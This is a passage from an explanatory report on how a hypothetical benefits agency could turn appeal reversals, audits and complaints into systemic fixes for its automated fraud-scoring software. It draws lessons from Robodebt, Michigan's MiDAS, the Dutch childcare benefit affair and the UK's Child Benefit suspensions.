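Once that month's appeals are finished, the agency can look up what happened to the wrong blocks in its sample. If claimants appealed six of the 30 and reviewers overturned five, appeals corrected about 17% of the errors. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 35%. Even at the top of that range, nearly two-thirds of the wrongly blocked claimants would still not have their money.

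## From one reversal to a corrected system

When the invented agency reversed the block on Leah Marsh's claim, it corrected one payment. Its software would still count duplicate payroll returns as income for Marsh's colleagues and anyone else whose employer made the same mistake. A review loop is meant to use that reversal to fix the system, so that people who never appealed also benefit.

Reviewers first categorize the cause of each reversal, and an analyst groups the causes to look for a shared fault. The agency then searches for the same fault among people who did not appeal, reopens their cases, fixes the source of the fault and checks new decisions to see whether the fix worked. An agency can easily stop after categorizing the causes, because by then everyone who appealed has an answer.

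### One cycle at the invented agency

In March the reviewers reverse 113 blocks and code 45 of them as "wrong input". That code is too broad to act on, because an old address and a false payroll match need different fixes. The free text beside it is more useful, because in 19 cases the reviewer has written that the same wages appear twice, which normally happens two or three times a month.

An analyst compares the 19 decision records. The claimants work for 11 employers, all of which use the same payroll program. Since an update in February, the program has given no confirmation after sending a return, so some payroll clerks send it again.

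The agency now has to find out how many people the fault affected. It searches the records of all 4,000 blocks for two returns with the same employee, employer, month and amount, and finds 150 cases. The search works only because the agency saved the inputs when it made each decision.

Employers confirm that 138 of the 150 were mistakes. The other 12 people did receive two equal payments, such as a month's wages and a bonus of the same size. The agency removes the duplicate from the 138 records and reruns the version of the model that made each decision. In 120 cases the score falls below 70, so the block was wrong. In the remaining 18 the score stays at 70 or above for other reasons.

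Of the 120 people wrongly blocked, 19 won an appeal, five lost one and 96 never appealed. The agency should reopen the remaining 101 cases itself and pay from the original date. If it only invited people to apply, it would mostly hear from those who were confident enough to appeal. It could also overlook the five who lost, because their files are marked "no error found".

Checking the 150 records at ten minutes each takes 25 hours, which is all the time the reviewers have left after appeals and exceptions. Handling the 101 cases as separate appeals would take about 150 hours. Reopening cases takes much longer when the records don't show which cases the fault affected. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* describes how flawed guidance led the DWP to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid. To find them, the department has to review 200,000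 cases, nearly eight for each carer affected, which will take about two years.

The fault is in the data, so the agency next changes how it accepts data. The software now ignores a second identical return until the employer confirms it. The agency keeps the threshold at 70 because raising it to 82 would release Marsh's claim, which scored 81, but also every other claim with a score from 70 to 81, and many of those are rightly blocked. It doesn't make the model less sensitive to payroll differences because that would help people who conceal wages.

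Before installing the new rule, staff run March's blocks through a copy of the software that includes it. The rule should release the 120 claims and keep the 12 genuine double payments blocked. Staff investigate any other decision that changes, and test a sample of approved claims in the same way.

Finally, the agency checks new decisions. The fault caused 120 of 4,000 blocks, or 3%. If the repair had done nothing, a random sample of 100 new blocks would still have about a 5% chance of containing no duplicates (0.97¹⁰⁰). With a sample of 300, the chance is about one in 10,000. Checking 300 files for this one fault takes 50 hours, so the agency has to borrow staff.

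The overall error rate would be a poor test of the repair. It should fall from 15% to about 12%, and an audit of 200 blocks, with a margin of error of five percentage points, could easily miss the drop.

### Thresholds, and who may restart the system

Without thresholds, managers can always wait for another month of data. The agency should set the thresholds before it sees the figures and name the person who must act when one is crossed.

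| Finding | Required action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Five reversals in a month with the same specific cause | Search all blocks for the fault within five working days | Head of reviews |
| One fault wrongly blocked at least 20 people | Reopen every case and stop blocks that rely on the faulty data | Manager responsible for the software |
| At least 12 wrong blocks in a monthly random sample of 40 | Stop all new blocks the same day | Head of reviews, with no discretion to wait |
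| A repaired fault returns within three months | Bring in an outside investigator | Chief executive |

The threshold of 12 in 40 rarely stops the system by accident. If the true error rate is 15%, only about 1% of samples will contain 12 or more wrong blocks, compared with about 93% if the rate has risen to 40%. At 30%, the chance is only a little over half, so the agency might need a second month to notice. Fully auditing 40 cases takes 60 hours a month, which the agency would have to add to its budget.

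A stop also costs money. The agency normally blocks about 920 claims a week, and paying £100 on each would cost £92,000 a week. If 30% of the blocks would have been wrong, about £64,000 of that would go to people who were not entitled to it. The agency should therefore limit the stop to the affected group when it can identify one. During a general stop, staff can examine the most suspicious claims by hand and pay the rest provisionally.

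An agency cannot decide from statistics alone how many wrong decisions are too many. In its 2024 pilot of the travel data, HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants. According to the National Audit Office, 61% of them were ineligible, which left about 1,400 who were eligible. HMRC considered this a good result because its other Child Benefit checks found fraud or error in only half of cases. The invented agency's rule would almost certainly have stopped the pilot. Staff whose success is measured in savings will tend to accept more wrong suspensions than claimants would, so someone responsible for how claimants are treated should help set the threshold.

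The team that runs the software should not be able to restart it alone, because that team has to answer for the savings lost during the stop. A senior official outside the team should approve the restart, and only after the head of reviews confirms that the agency has found the cause, reopened the affected cases and tested the repair. Nobody at HMRC had that role in 2025. Staff agreed at a workshop to drop the early payroll check, and internal auditors later found that no senior official was responsible for the scheme.

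A restart should begin with few cases. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it opened 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one. In April it moved to 100 a week and put a new group of senior managers in charge of further increases. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, compared with fewer than 2,000 if it had stayed at 100 a week, and had closed only about 650. Some delay is unavoidable because claimants need time to reply, but HMRC was expanding the scheme before it knew how most of the new cases would end.

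Later changes to a system can undo a repair. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require an agency to go through a new legal process whenever an update to its AI effectively changed the rule it applied. The invented agency could adopt a simpler version by testing stored cases and a new random sample after every change to the model, threshold, data source or search period. HMRC's accidental change from a one-year to a five-year search would have required such a test.

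### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful as the department used it.

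In November 2014, the department responsible for social policy received legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. According to the Law Society Journal, the inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on to Human Services at the time.

People who received debts then began to win appeals. Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, says the tribunal first questioned averaging in decisions made in 2016. He was a minister criticising the previous government, but the inquiry made similar findings about 2017. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not by itself establish a debt.

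The department did not appeal against Carney's decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. Without an appeal, the reasoning in each case stayed between the department and the person who had won. An appeal would have taken the question to the tribunal's second tier, whose decisions are public, and other people with debts could then have relied on the answer.

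Another 114 tribunal decisions accepted averaging, but the inquiry found that they had not considered the relevant law. An official who only counted results might have thought the method was sound, so a review loop also needs someone to read the reasons.

That did not happen. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports evidence from a Ms Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, that its 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 3,250 hours, about what two or three of the invented agency's reviewers work in a year. If clerks had labelled each decision by its legal ground, a lawyer would have needed to read only those on averaging.

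Litigation ended the practice. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, and the court never ruled on the method. That November, the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts solely from averages, five years after the legal advice. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme had been under heavy public criticism since the end of 2016. By the time the practice stopped, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people had taken their own lives while it pursued them for false debts.

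In *Learning from merits review*, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman has since advised every agency whose decisions go to the tribunal to learn systematically from the results.

### The 93% error finding in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and could spread a person's earnings over weeks they had not worked. The agency sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and the software could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Penalties reached four times the overpayment.

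The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement. The agency withdrew 20,965 of them. The figure therefore does not describe the agency's decisions in general. Some people whose fraud findings were withdrawn still owed money, because a person can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

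The full review covered 62,784 findings. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. That is about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70% of the total. Staff still wrongly accused thousands of people, and their lower error rate does not measure how much they helped, because they may have received different kinds of cases.

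A judge could cancel one claimant's penalty but had no power over the software. In April 2015 a federal lawsuit challenged the practice itself. The agency stopped making fully automated findings later that year. It finished reviewing the old ones in August 2017, after further pressure from a member of Congress.

### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

Parents in the Netherlands often lost their appeals, so counting reversals would not have revealed the problem. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance. If a parent could not prove a small part of the costs, the authority might demand the whole year's benefit back. Software selected some applications for closer checks, and one factor in its risk score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

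Until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A reviewer following that reading would have coded these cases as "no error found". Reviewers cannot correct a mistake they share, so a review loop has to include complaints about the rule itself.

The National Ombudsman had criticised the authority in August 2017 for its treatment of 232 families in one fraud investigation. Journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee described the parents' treatment as an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, though software did not cause every case.

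### The latest figures on Child Benefit

HMRC's suspensions of 2025 affected fewer people and ended much sooner. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the 23,800 enquiries by 27 July 2026. It had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and found 9,300, or 39%, ineligible.

Earlier figures gave a very different impression. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that HMRC had found just under 5% of the claimants non-compliant, with 5,600 cases open. By February, 41% of closed cases were ineligible. HMRC had settled the eligible cases first, and many of the cases still open involved people who had not replied. It also corrected recording errors in its early reports, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update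 on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Almost half of the first 650 cases closed under the restarted scheme were ineligible, but the thousands still open may also turn out differently.

Grouping the cases by region would have exposed one fault early. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. The flight data did not record anyone who came home across the land border. HMRC now excludes residents who leave through the Republic.

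Problems came to light in mid-October 2025 through phone calls, members of parliament and the press, and HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family that HMRC mistook for emigrants because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

When HMRC stopped, it had not yet acted on about 14,700 matches. At the same rate, some 8,900 of them would have been eligible claimants, who were spared. Formal appeals played little part in the decision to stop, since claimants could appeal only after HMRC had ended their entitlement. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each.

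| Case | People affected | Early warning | Time to correction | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 381,000 | Legal advice, November 2014 | Five years | Test cases in the Federal Court |
| Michigan | About 44,000 wrong findings | Lawsuit, April 2015 | Months to stop; over two years to review old cases | The lawsuit and political pressure |
| Dutch childcare benefit | More than 40,000 parents | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Over two years until the court changed its reading | Press, parliament and a new court ruling |
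| UK Child Benefit | About 14,400 eligible claimants | Calls and press reports, October 2025 | Two to four weeks; safer restart in March 2026 | Calls, press and members of parliament |

The dates in the table are not strictly comparable, because some warnings were private and others came only after the harm was widespread. HMRC also had an advantage over the other bodies, because it suspended thousands of payments within a few weeks and the complaints arrived together. A fault that harmed 50 people a month would not have produced such a surge.

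### Reviews that looked for shared faults

The Mayo Clinic, a hospital group in the United States, offers a better example of a deliberate search. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff there. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides between January and June 2023. Eight of the 11 had been overridden at a steady rate, and overrides of the other three had risen sharply.

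A panel of more than 30 specialists reviewed the worst alerts. They could explain the steady ones, including four that the hospital could not simply remove because they existed to meet regulations. But they did not recognise one of the three that had risen. It warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation measures for an infection, and it accounted for almost 10% of overrides.

Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews at the site with the most overrides revealed other causes. The hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around the time of the rise. The alert went to bedside nurses as well as infection control staff, and many of the nurses were new and thought the check was not their job. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

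Al Wahsh and colleagues say that their approach improved the alerts, but report no override rates from after the change. Their study is good evidence that a small team can trace a fault among 1,500 alerts in a few months, but much weaker evidence that the repair worked. It also gives the invented agency a reason to investigate rising reversals even when nobody has changed the software, because the conditions in which it is used may have changed.

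*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus, 2019) shows how a review can run for years without reducing errors. For nearly 15 years, staff lawyers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5% of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

Random selection let the researchers compare reviewed drafts with similar unreviewed ones. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the review did not appreciably change how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the decision. Internal records suggested that this was because the Board also used the programme to report its accuracy, so finding more errors would have made its performance look worse.

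The study tested corrections to individual drafts, but not what would happen if the Board used the errors to change its rules or training. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes something closer to that approach, used for disability claims at the US Social Security Administration. The Administration's Appeals Council recorded why it sent decisions back, looked for patterns and let judges see the reasons in their own cases. Ray and Lubbers consider the effort a success, but Ray had helped to run it, and they had no random comparison like the one at the Board. The invented agency should at least keep its search for errors separate from the figures it uses to judge its managers.

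### Retraining a model on appeals

An agency with many appeal results may be tempted to retrain the model on them. Suppose the 600 wrong blocks are split equally between people who use the agency's website and people who need an interpreter, but the website users appeal much more often. The agency labels each reversed block as a mistake and every other block as correct.

| | Website users | People who need an interpreter |
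|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals against them | 105 (35%) | 15 (5%) |
| Reversed, so labelled as mistakes | 84 | 12 |
| Wrong blocks labelled as correct | 216 | 288 |

In the training data, the old model appears to have made seven times as many mistakes about website users as about the other group, although it made the same number about each. The new model will probably block fewer website users and keep blocking the other group, so the next round of appeals will contain the same distortion. Training only on appealed cases avoids labelling claimants who did not appeal as rightly blocked, but the other group would still hardly appear in the data.

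Audit samples can reduce the bias because the agency chooses them at random. If an audit showed that appeals had corrected 28% of the mistakes in the first group and 4% in the second, the agency could count each reversal about 3.6 times in the first group and 25 times in the second. Each group would then contribute 300 mistakes again. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting.

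The method would make twelve people stand in for 300, so one unusual case could distort the model. If nobody in a group appeals, weighting can't help. An audit of 200 blocks would also find only about 15 wrong ones in each group, far too few to measure a rate of 4%. The agency should audit more cases from groups that rarely appeal and add those cases to the training data.

The cause of the error also affects how the agency should use the case in training. Marsh's original record counted payroll income twice. If the agency labels that record "wrongly blocked" and trains on it, the model may learn to ignore gaps between payroll and declared income, even when someone is concealing wages. The agency should train on the corrected income or leave the case out.

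### Appeals, audits, complaints and lawsuits

Appeals are good at finding rare faults that claimants can easily recognise. Suppose the software mixes up two people's records in 20 cases a month, and four of the 40 people involved appeal. Those four will explain what happened. A random audit of 200 of the 4,000 blocks would include one of the 20 cases on average, and would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

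Audits work better than appeals when a fault is common but hard for claimants to see. If an outdated rent limit wrongly blocked 400 people, perhaps only four would know enough to appeal, but an audit would contain about 40 hours' worth of evidence in about 20 files.

Each of those files might take two hours because staff would have to confirm the rent with the landlord, but a handful would be enough to show the pattern.

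Collective complaints can reveal a pattern without the organisation's data or cooperation. An adviser who sees the same odd letter from five clients may notice the fault before the agency does, and the complaint against Uber on behalf of 171 drivers led to a ruling on the practice as a whole. But somebody has to organise such complaints, and they cannot show how common a fault is. The agency should count cases reported by advisers towards its threshold of five and then measure the fault with an audit.

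Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and an organisation can sometimes avoid a ruling by giving one person what they asked for, as happened with Masterton's debt. Lawsuits are most useful when an organisation knows about a fault and refuses to correct it. Its coded reversals would then help the claimants by showing when it first knew about the fault.
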